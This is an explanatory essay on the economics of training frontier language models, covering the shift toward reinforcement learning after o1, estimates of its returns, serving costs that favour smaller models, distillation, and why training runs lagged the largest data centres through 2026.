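OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the finished products became far better at mathematics, science and programming. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The best-known explanation for the shift is that in late 2024 developers could improve a model more cheaply with extra reinforcement learning than with extra pretraining, because they had done so little reinforcement learning until then.

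### Tripling the smaller part

Test scores tend to rise by a roughly constant amount each time a developer multiplies compute by the same factor. If tripling pretraining compute and tripling post-training compute give similar gains, the developer should triple whichever is smaller, because that costs less.

Epoch AI estimates that until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling post-training adds only $4 million. Scaling up post-training became attractive around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Epoch judges that with the new methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, so a developer could get the same gain for a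 hundredth of the price.

DeepSeek's figures fit the 100-to-1 ratio. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, or 3.75% of its pretraining. That percentage evidently compares chip time, since it implies about 2.7 million hours of pretraining, slightly less than the 2.8 million reported for V3 as a whole. At the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed for reinforcement learning, the 100,000 hours would produce 1.8e22 to 7.1e22 FLOP, or 0.5–2% of V3's pretraining compute.

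Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a much higher estimate for R1, 6e23 FLOP or about 20% of pretraining. But 100,000 H800-hours at full BF16 speed would produce only 3.6e23 FLOP, so the estimate is probably too high unless R1 used far more reinforcement learning than R1-Zero. The same article estimates about 1e23 FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, under 1% of its base model's pretraining, and under 0.01% of pretraining for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models had already been trained on reasoning examples generated by other companies' models, which probably reduced the reinforcement learning they needed.

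### How much pretraining the new methods replaced

Epoch estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training that uses these methods performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without them. The final run then costs $22 million instead of $202 million. The illustration leaves out experiments, which became more expensive.

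The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, then divided that by the amount GPT-4o actually used. On the science questions of GPQA, the ratio was about 9x. Across several tests and models, including Claude, the ratios ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

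The table shows how much the illustration changes within that range:

| Pretraining replaced | Pretraining cost | Total with $2 million of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (no gain) | $200 million | $202 million |
| 3x | $67 million | $69 million |
| 10x | $20 million | $22 million |
| 100x | $2 million | $4 million |

The 3x row may be the fairest measure of what the extra training achieved, because reasoning models score higher partly by writing more before they answer. Epoch tried to separate the two effects by treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which is a plausible guess. By this estimate, training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would split into roughly threefold from each. Longer thinking also made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, and the model has to generate that extra text every time someone uses it.

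The gain also depends on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking time, the gain was four times as large on a mathematics competition as on GPQA. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch checked, including guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Most benchmarks use tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning, so the average probably overstates the gain on ordinary work. But Epoch did not correct for better pretraining methods, which could make its estimate too low.

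The tenfold figure is also uncertain for GPT-4.5, because Epoch measured it on smaller models such as GPT-4o. The figure is good evidence of a large saving on mathematics and science, but the $22 million is only an illustration.

### Why OpenAI did not post-train a larger model

The price argument doesn't explain why OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 already existed, and applying the same reinforcement learning to it should have given a better result. OpenAI could also have kept the small model and post-trained it until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's.

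Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training tasks to scale up reinforcement learning on a larger model. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more compute on a larger model because the model generates its own attempts. If the rumoured sizes are right, about 1 trillion active parameters for GPT-4.5 and 250 billion for GPT-5, GPT-4.5 needed about four times as many operations per generated token, so the same experimental compute would have produced about a quarter as many attempts.

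Extending post-training on the small model would have required more good tasks than developers had. In Epoch's illustration, raising total spending on a $20 million model to $200 million means spending $180 million on post-training, 90 times the original $2 million. Developers had no tested method for reinforcement learning at that scale, and people need time to design and check the tasks.

OpenAI was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw that as "a big disaster". OpenAI has not confirmed these reasons, but they explain why it might have passed over a stronger model that would have taken longer to finish.

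### When the cheap growth runs out

Reinforcement learning was a bargain only while it was a small part of the bill. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, almost certainly counting only reinforcement learning, and released it four months later. Continued at that pace, reinforcement learning would grow a thousandfold in a year. The table starts it at 1% of pretraining and keeps pretraining fixed at 1:

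| Months | Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth of the total in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1x |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 16 | 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Reinforcement learning compute grows a hundredfold in the first eight months while total training compute only doubles. After that, the total has to grow almost as fast as reinforcement learning compute. No company's chip supply grows ninefold in four months, so reinforcement learning has to slow to the growth rate of total training compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 4x a year. Epoch expected this slowdown by 2026. In July 2025, ten months after o1-preview, xAI claimed that its reinforcement learning compute for Grok 4 had reached the scale of pretraining.

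By Denain and Wu's figures, a chip does 2.3 to 7 times as many operations an hour in pretraining as in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would therefore take up as much chip time as pretraining about one and a half to three and a half months before it matched pretraining in FLOP, so chip supply becomes a constraint sooner than it appears from the table.

Epoch used this reasoning to forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra very likely did. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that its run cost $500 million to $1 billion, but gives no source for the assumption that it lasted 90 to 120 days. Total training compute might not have risen if developers had run out of good tasks, because reinforcement learning could have stalled while it still used little compute.

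### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord accepts that early reinforcement learning took little compute but argues that it scales badly. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%. In the other, letting the model think 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added about 16 points, while each tenfold increase in thinking time added about 30.

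Going from 20% to 80% at 16 points per factor of ten takes a several-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning, which Ord rounds to 10,000x. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows nearly the same rate, 62 points over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, as expected if GPT-5 had ten times more reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much GPT-5 had.

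Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, which grew about 100-fold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Other researchers estimate that a model needs about 1,000 times more thinking for a gain as large as one of those steps. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking, so it would take a millionfold increase. Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had already scaled reinforcement learning by about that much while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the whole cost by a million.

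This conflicts with Epoch's claim that tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. At Ord's rate, tripling pretraining is worth 27 times more reinforcement learning. A simple formula shows what follows from the disagreement. Suppose the score depends on pretraining compute P and reinforcement-learning compute R:

score = a × log P + b × log R

Let P and R be the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. An extra unit of compute adds a/P to the score in pretraining and b/R in reinforcement learning. The best split makes these gains equal, so R/P = b/a. Under Epoch's claim, b/a is at least 1, so reinforcement learning should get at least half of the compute. At Ord's rate, b/a is one third, so it should get a quarter.

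Under either assumption, a developer that starts at 1% should shift compute heavily towards reinforcement learning until it reaches the best split, then scale pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Under Ord's rate, the growth that adds little to total compute therefore ends sooner, but pretraining does not become less attractive. His more pessimistic conclusion, that longer thinking is the only form of scaling left, holds only if pretraining has also stalled.

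### Replies and later measurements

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that longer thinking is often the more efficient way to solve tasks a model can already do. But it calls the data behind the 10,000x figure thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and the slopes rest on a few points. Epoch also expects the slope to have improved, because OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the cost.

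Epoch's evidence for this is a study by Khatri and colleagues, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 systems to compare reinforcement learning methods. The best method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. Doubling Ord's slope would reduce his 10,000x to 100x and raise reinforcement learning's best share in the formula above from 25% to 40%. But the study's largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, roughly a thousandth of the chip time that Grok 4's reinforcement learning may have taken.

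The same study also found a limit. For a fixed model and set of tasks, the results followed this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after compute C. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The middle of the curve looks like the straight lines that Ord read from OpenAI's charts, but near A, more compute adds almost nothing. The ceiling depends on the method. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

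It is unclear whether large runs are near such a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to results from reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model, then trained it for almost twice as long to see which predicted better. A run on mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and coding levelled off. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported steady gains for the company's flagship, including on tasks outside the training set, but gave the amount of reinforcement learning only in training steps.

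The most direct test of how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning used chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Given the same amount of reinforcement learning, models that were better at predicting the human games after pretraining went on to solve more puzzles. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Pretraining therefore makes later reinforcement learning more productive, an effect the simple formula above leaves out.

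Shen and colleagues used a curve fitted to the chess results to calculate that reinforcement learning should take about 20% of the compute for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Those shares are close to what Ord's rate implies. They are measured in FLOP, and because chips are less efficient at reinforcement learning, 28% of the FLOP would take 47% to 73% of the chip time.

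The largest budget in that calculation was 1e21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 1e26 run, so the trend may not continue at that scale. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which is theoretical, also gives pretraining the largest share, but its best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget at first and then falls. Neither result suggests that developers will scale reinforcement learning alone.

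### Whether pretraining had stopped paying

A rival explanation is that developers turned to reinforcement learning because larger pretraining runs no longer improved their models enough. News outlets declared in autumn 2024 that scaling was dead, and the release of GPT-4.5 the following February seemed to confirm it. OpenAI announced only a month and a half later that it would withdraw the model.

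In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, Trevor Chow (writing as tmychow) tested this explanation with Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text-only models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta probably trained them with similar methods, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. Chow fitted curves of benchmark score against pretraining compute and extended them to GPT-4.5, assuming 2.5e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and ten times that for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curves.

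The comparison extends the curves to almost seven times the compute of the largest Llama model. It also assumes that GPT-4.5 took 2.5e26 FLOP, which is close to the most likely figure of about 2e26. If GPT-4.5 took less, it did even better for its compute. Epoch's benchmark imputation is less favorable, since GPT-4.5 scored like a model trained with only 6.4e25 FLOP. Part of the difference may be that Epoch's curve also includes models more efficient than Llama 3. This evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was a reasonable result compared with Llama 3 but a mediocre one compared with the best developers' models.

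A commenter on Chow's post pointed out that post-training had improved between generations and may have targeted the benchmarks more closely, so comparing finished models can't isolate what pretraining contributed. OpenAI's prediction errors avoid this problem, and GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-5.2 on that measure suggests that the larger run did improve the base model. Raschka takes the whole series as evidence that pretraining is not plateauing, although better data and methods contributed to the gains of 2026.

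GPT-4.5 could therefore be on trend and still disappoint customers. Ten times more pretraining gave roughly the expected gain, but cheaper methods had by then given smaller models comparable gains. In a post quoted by Transformer, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, described pretraining as "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Chow expects developers to return to pretraining, partly because reinforcement learning has to cover each field separately and can damage skills in others. Cheng and colleagues observed such damage after training two models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse.

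OpenAI may also have tried to scale pretraining and failed. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that SemiAnalysis traces o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series to base models from the GPT-4o era. OpenAI has never confirmed this. SemiAnalysis also told clients in July 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model. Failed runs and the low cost of reinforcement learning could both have contributed to the shift, since a developer can more easily accept a weak base model when it has another way to improve its products.

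Trouble at OpenAI can explain only part of the shift. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, not only OpenAI's but also others such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

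## Why cheaper serving favours smaller models, and what distillation adds

Reinforcement learning gave developers one reason to keep their models small, and the cost of running finished models, called serving or inference, gave them another. A company trains a model once but runs it for every user request, and a larger model needs more computation for each token. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) says that from 2020 to early 2023, developers chose a model's size to get the most capability out of its training compute. After the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, demand rose so fast that serving became a large part of their costs, and the leading models began to shrink.

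### How serving cost grows with size

To generate a token, a chip does about two FLOP per active parameter, and it also has to fetch the parameters from its memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with the simplest case, in which one chip handles short requests and every parameter is active. The chip time per token is the larger of two quantities:

chip time per token = max( p × N / (b × B), 2 × N / C )

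N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory speed in bytes per second, C the chip's speed in FLOP/s, and b the batch size, the number of users the chip serves at once. The chip fetches the parameters once for the whole batch, so the first term shrinks as more users join, while the second stays the same. The two are equal when b = pC/2B, and beyond that point a larger batch only makes users wait longer.

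An Nvidia H200's memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so fetching the parameters of a model with 50 billion one-byte parameters takes 10.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $5.79 if the chip serves a single user and 3 cents if it serves 206 users at once. No real service reaches these ideal speeds, but both times are proportional to the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size doubles the cost at any batch size.

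In a mixture-of-experts model, the arithmetic depends only on the active parameters. The memory term shrinks less, because serving a large batch of users requires nearly every expert. The company can make up for this with even larger batches if it has enough users.

Larger models are also slower. A company can split a model across more chips so that each one fetches a smaller share, but the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer. In Erdil's analysis, the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, so at top speed a model eight times larger takes about twice as long per token, however many chips the company uses. In the same analysis, running any model at its top speed costs about three times the minimum. Speeds and prices on the market in 2024 showed a similar pattern. Apart from Groq, which makes its own chips,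 the fastest provider served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for $0.20 per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for $0.90.

### How much a server can hold

The memory has to hold all of a model's parameters, including the experts that are idle for a given token. It also needs room for the stored results of each user's conversation. The table assumes that the parameters get half of the memory:

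| System | Memory | Largest model at 1 byte per parameter | Largest model at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.3 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| Server with eight H200s | 1.1 TB | 0.6 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack with 72 GPUs | about 13 TB | 6.5 trillion | 13 trillion |

Meta sized its released Llama 4 models to fit on one server or less. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 Herd*, Scout fits on a single H100 at half a byte per parameter, and Maverick runs on one server of eight H100s. Just storing Behemoth's nearly 2 trillion parameters at one byte each would take two H200 servers. If GPT-4.5 had the rumoured 10 to 15 trillion parameters, storing them the same way would have taken 9 to 14 servers.

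A company can spread a model over several servers, but the links between servers are much slower than those inside one. Companies therefore usually give each server a consecutive block of layers, so only one server at a time works on a given token. Suppose a model takes up 5 TB. A server's eight H200s read 38 TB a second from memory, so a token needs at least 130 milliseconds to pass through all the servers, and a user gets fewer than eight tokens a second. In a GB200 rack, all 72 GPUs work on the token together and read 576 TB a second, which allows about 115 tokens a second. Techniques such as guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together can speed up both systems, but they don't remove the difference.

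### GPT-4.5's price and withdrawal

GPT-4.5 shows what happened when a company offered a very large model before it had such racks. The table gives OpenAI's prices per million tokens, and the cost of a request in which the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000:

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | $2.50 | $10 | 1.8 cents |
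| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 | 37.5 cents |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | 1.4 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 | 4.5 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | 8 cents |

The first two rows come from Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025). Six months after GPT-4.5, GPT-5's input price was a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's.

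GPT-4.5 gave customers a modest improvement for the money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that, in OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred its answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the type of question. It also cites an independent coding test on which GPT-4.5 scored 45%, about twice GPT-4o's 23% but below the 48% of DeepSeek V3, which has only 37 billion active parameters.

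OpenAI warned at GPT-4.5's launch that it might not keep the "very large and compute-intensive" model in its API, the service developers use to access its models. On 14 April 2025 it told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 on 14 July. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 instead, both at $2 per million input tokens. According to Techzine, a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in important areas at a much lower cost, and that the withdrawal would help OpenAI concentrate on future models. Paying ChatGPT customers could still use GPT-4.5.

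Some developers thought the replacement was worse. In the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), one wrote that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on their own tests but was "far from 4.5-preview". A developer in the same thread was already reluctant to use GPT-4.5 because of its price.

### Training a smaller model on more data

A developer that expects heavy use can train a smaller model on more data until it matches a larger one. The standard description of the exchange comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

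L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.336 + 410.7 / D^0.283

A model's average prediction error on ordinary text (L) depends on its number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D). Too few parameters and too little data each add to the error, so more of one can offset less of the other. Researchers call the combination that reaches a given error with the least training compute "compute-optimal". In the Chinchilla fit, this combination has roughly 20 tokens per parameter for small models and more for large ones.

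That calculation ignores serving. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added it by minimising the total of both:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens served)

One of their examples is a model of 30 billion parameters trained on 1.56 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of 1.96, of which 0.12 comes from its limited size and 0.15 from its limited data. A model of 16.4 billion parameters trained on 3.27 trillion tokens reaches the same 1.96, with the two contributions swapped. The table adds a third model that they sized for even heavier use:

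| | 30 billion parameters | 16.4 billion | 13.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.8e23 FLOP | 3.2e23 | 3.6e23 |
| Total with 5 trillion tokens served | 5.8e23 | 4.9e23 | 5.0e23 |
| Total with 10 trillion tokens served | 8.8e23 | 6.5e23 | 6.3e23 |

Training the 16.4-billion-parameter model takes 15% more compute, but serving each token takes 45% less. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and after 5 trillion, total compute is 16% lower. However, the developer has to guess the demand before training, because it can't change the model's size afterwards.

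The case for small models is stronger in dollars, because chips do much less useful work per hour when they generate text than when they train. Assuming 50% utilisation in training and 1% in generation, Sardana and colleagues found that the cheapest model for the same 5 trillion tokens has only 8.6 billion parameters and trains on 12.1 trillion tokens. It costs $4.5 million to train and serve, compared with $10.8 million for the 30-billion-parameter model, but uses more than twice as much training compute (6.2e23 FLOP). Serving costs can therefore favour a smaller model with a larger training run.

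The 1% is probably too low for a company that serves many users in large batches, which would make the cheapest model somewhat larger. The formula is also less accurate at such extreme ratios of data to size. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Error kept falling as the ratio rose, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict. At 1,400 tokens per parameter, the 8.6-billion-parameter model would probably need even more data than the calculation gives.

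Meta's dense models are a clear example of the same practice. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, so the compute rose 7.5-fold while the size stayed the same. GPT-4o may be another example. Erdil inferred from its speed and price that it had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's count, but warned that this could be off by a factor of two. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second at $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo produced at most 55 a second at $30 per million. If all 200 billion parameters are active, Epoch's estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP implies training on about 32 trillion tokens. On these estimates, GPT-4o would be much smaller than GPT-4 but have taken more compute to train.

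A low price or high speed is therefore evidence that a model is small, but very weak evidence about its training compute. Serving costs can explain only part of why most leading models stayed below three times GPT-4's compute, and only indirectly, because chips that serve users aren't available for training. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the choice to the publication Transformer as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. For a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, serving 90 trillion tokens takes as many FLOP as pretraining did. If generating text runs at a quarter of the utilisation of training, generating about 22 trillion tokens takes as much chip time as pretraining. Reasoning models reach that point sooner because their outputs are much longer.

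### How distillation works

Distillation is another way to get more out of a small model. Engineers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student, and they have two main methods:

1. The teacher writes text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the developer adds it to the student's training data. This needs only the teacher's output, so a company can also do it with a competitor's model.
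2. The teacher processes existing text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The student then trains to reproduce these probabilities as well as to predict the text itself. This needs access to the teacher's internal values.

The probabilities carry more information than the text. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the hot" and the next word is "tea". Ordinary pretraining rewards the student only for "tea". A teacher might give 45% to "tea", 40% to "coffee" and 10% to "water", so the student learns from a single sentence that coffee was nearly as likely and that "gravel" was not. Engineers call the teacher's probabilities soft targets and the actual next token the hard target. The student's error combines the two:

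error = w × (error on soft targets) + (1 − w) × (error on hard targets)

Meta used this method for Llama 4 Maverick, with Behemoth as the teacher, and varied the weight w during training. Most of the soft targets came from Behemoth's pretraining, where it already had to predict every token of its training data, so Meta reused those predictions. For data that only Maverick trained on, Meta ran Behemoth separately.

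The reuse saved a lot of compute. A forward pass through Behemoth takes about 576 billion FLOP per token, while training Maverick takes 102 billion per token for the forward and backward passes together. Running Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3e25 FLOP, nearly six times as much as training Maverick.

Meta reported substantial quality gains from distilling Behemoth into Maverick, but published no comparison with an undistilled Maverick. Distillation may explain part of Maverick's lead over Scout, but Maverick also has almost four times as many total parameters. Meta credits Behemoth for both models at the top of its announcement, but describes the distillation method only for Maverick.

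Outsiders mostly have to guess whether closed models were distilled. Erdil thought in December 2024 that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably learned from larger models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* describes a rumour that Anthropic had trained Sonnet on synthetic data from Opus 3.5, a larger model it never released. Amodei's denial that a larger model was involved rules out both methods of distillation, but only for Sonnet. OpenAI has made no similar statement about GPT-4o.

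### Counting the teacher's compute

Whether the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total depends on the question. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI raises this as a reason why "training compute" is hard to define, and leaves it open. A general formula is:

total = student's training + 2 × (teacher's active parameters) × (tokens the teacher processes for the student) + s × (teacher's training)

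Here s is the share of the teacher's training charged to the student, from 0 to 1. For Maverick, the choices give totals that differ by a factor of 24:

| What counts | Training compute | Multiple of Maverick alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick alone | 2.2e24 FLOP | 1 |
| Maverick, and separate Behemoth predictions for a tenth of its tokens | 3.5e24 | 1.6 |
| Maverick, and separate Behemoth predictions for all its tokens | 1.5e25 | 6.6 |
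| Maverick, and all of Behemoth's pretraining | 5.4e25 | 24 |

The second row is probably closest to the extra compute Meta used for Maverick on top of Behemoth, although the one-tenth figure is a guess. The last row is a better measure of the compute needed to build Maverick from nothing, but it is misleading when one teacher has several students. If Meta had distilled three models like Maverick and counted all of Behemoth's compute toward each, their totals would add up to 1.6e26 FLOP, even though the chips had done less than 6e25.

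Adding teachers' compute to their students' would hardly change the trend in the largest runs. Maverick and Behemoth together took only 4% more compute than Behemoth alone, which is already in Epoch's data. The trend would be too low only if a company released a student but kept its larger teacher secret, leaving the largest run out of the data. When a company distils a competitor's model, the problem is different, because another company trained the teacher and the compute it used is often unknown. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses this as a possible way for Chinese and open-model companies to keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

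### Could OpenAI have distilled a larger GPT-5?

Epoch AI accepts that lower serving costs were probably one of OpenAI's reasons for not increasing GPT-5's pretraining, but doubts that they mattered much. If OpenAI had worried only about speed and cost, it could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. It already had a large model to distill, since GPT-4.5 was finished by February 2025.

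Rumoured model sizes imply that GPT-5's pretraining took 4.5e25 FLOP for 30 trillion tokens. If GPT-4.5 had 1 trillion active parameters, running it over the same tokens for distillation would have added 6e25 FLOP, for a total of about 1.1e26. That is half the most likely figure for GPT-4.5 itself, and OpenAI could have managed it. Having GPT-4.5 write a trillion tokens of synthetic text would have taken only 2e24 FLOP, though chips run at low utilisation when generating text.

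The counterpoint is sound on cost but weaker on time, because OpenAI would have had to distil the smaller model before starting the reinforcement learning that made GPT-5 competitive. GPT-4.5 also couldn't have taught the smaller model to reason at length, and the gains came from long reasoning. GPT-5.2's weak prediction score suggests that OpenAI did not distil GPT-4.5 thoroughly into its next base models, because a student model trained on GPT-4.5's probabilities throughout pretraining would probably have scored better.

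### Larger racks in 2026

Until 2025, the memory of a server made it hard to use a large pretraining run well. With one parameter in eight active and 120 training tokens per active parameter, the ratio assumed earlier for Claude Mythos 5, a compute-optimal model has the sizes below. The last two columns give the number of systems needed to hold one copy at half a byte per parameter, again using half of the memory:

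| Pretraining compute | Active parameters | Total parameters | Eight-H200 servers | GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1e25 FLOP (about GPT-4) | 0.17 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.1e26 FLOP (about GPT-4.5) | 0.54 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 4 | 1 |
| 7.8e26 FLOP (about GPT-6 Astra) | 1.0 trillion | 8.3 trillion | 8 | 1 |

These are the sizes the rule of thumb recommends, and real models may differ. In 2024, a developer with 2e26 FLOP of training compute could build the recommended model and serve it slowly from four linked servers, or overtrain a smaller one and give up some quality. GB200 racks remove this tradeoff, even for a developer with four times as much training compute. The racks also help with reinforcement learning, which has the same memory limits.

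Prices fit this account. OpenAI charges eight times as much for Astra's input as it did for GPT-5's, but less than a seventh of GPT-4.5's price, which suggests that larger flagships have become affordable to serve. Profit margins also affect both comparisons. Oracle began delivering the racks to Abilene a month before GPT-4.5's withdrawal from the API took effect, but OpenAI did not bring the model back once it had them. GPT-4.5's training data was almost two years old when the model was withdrawn.

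Larger racks raise the limit on total parameters, but the arithmetic for each token still grows with the number of active parameters, so serving continues to favour small models. In 2024 Erdil calculated that the hardware of the time could serve a model of 100 trillion parameters, more than 50 times his figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens a second and about $3,000 per million output tokens. He expected most customers to do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer, because at that price the larger model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person.

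## Why the largest clusters did not yield equally large training runs

Serving costs and reinforcement learning gave developers reasons to keep their models small, but the sites where they train kept growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, since xAI's Colossus opened in 2024. By November 2026, the largest site could have completed a training run several times larger than any that outsiders have identified.

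### What the largest sites could have trained

Epoch counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. One H100-equivalent running for 90 days at 40% of BF16 peak does 3.1e21 FLOP. The table applies this to the largest operating site at four dates, and compares the result with the largest estimated run among the models released by then:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | 90 days of training | Largest estimated run | Ratio |
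|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Colossus (xAI) | 100,000 | 3.1e26 FLOP | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | 6 |
| July 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 9.2e26 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 2 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 2.3e27 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 5 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,475,000 | 4.5e27 | GPT-6 Astra, about 8e26 | 6 |

The ratio was lowest in mid-2025 because xAI had just used Colossus for Grok 3 and Grok 4. It rose again as larger sites opened but no proportionally larger model appeared. If Claude Mythos took 1.3e27 FLOP, the usual outside estimate, the ratios in the last two rows would be about 2 for May 2026 and 3.5 for November.

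Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the largest data center at the time, could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Those runs would total 1.5e27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4.

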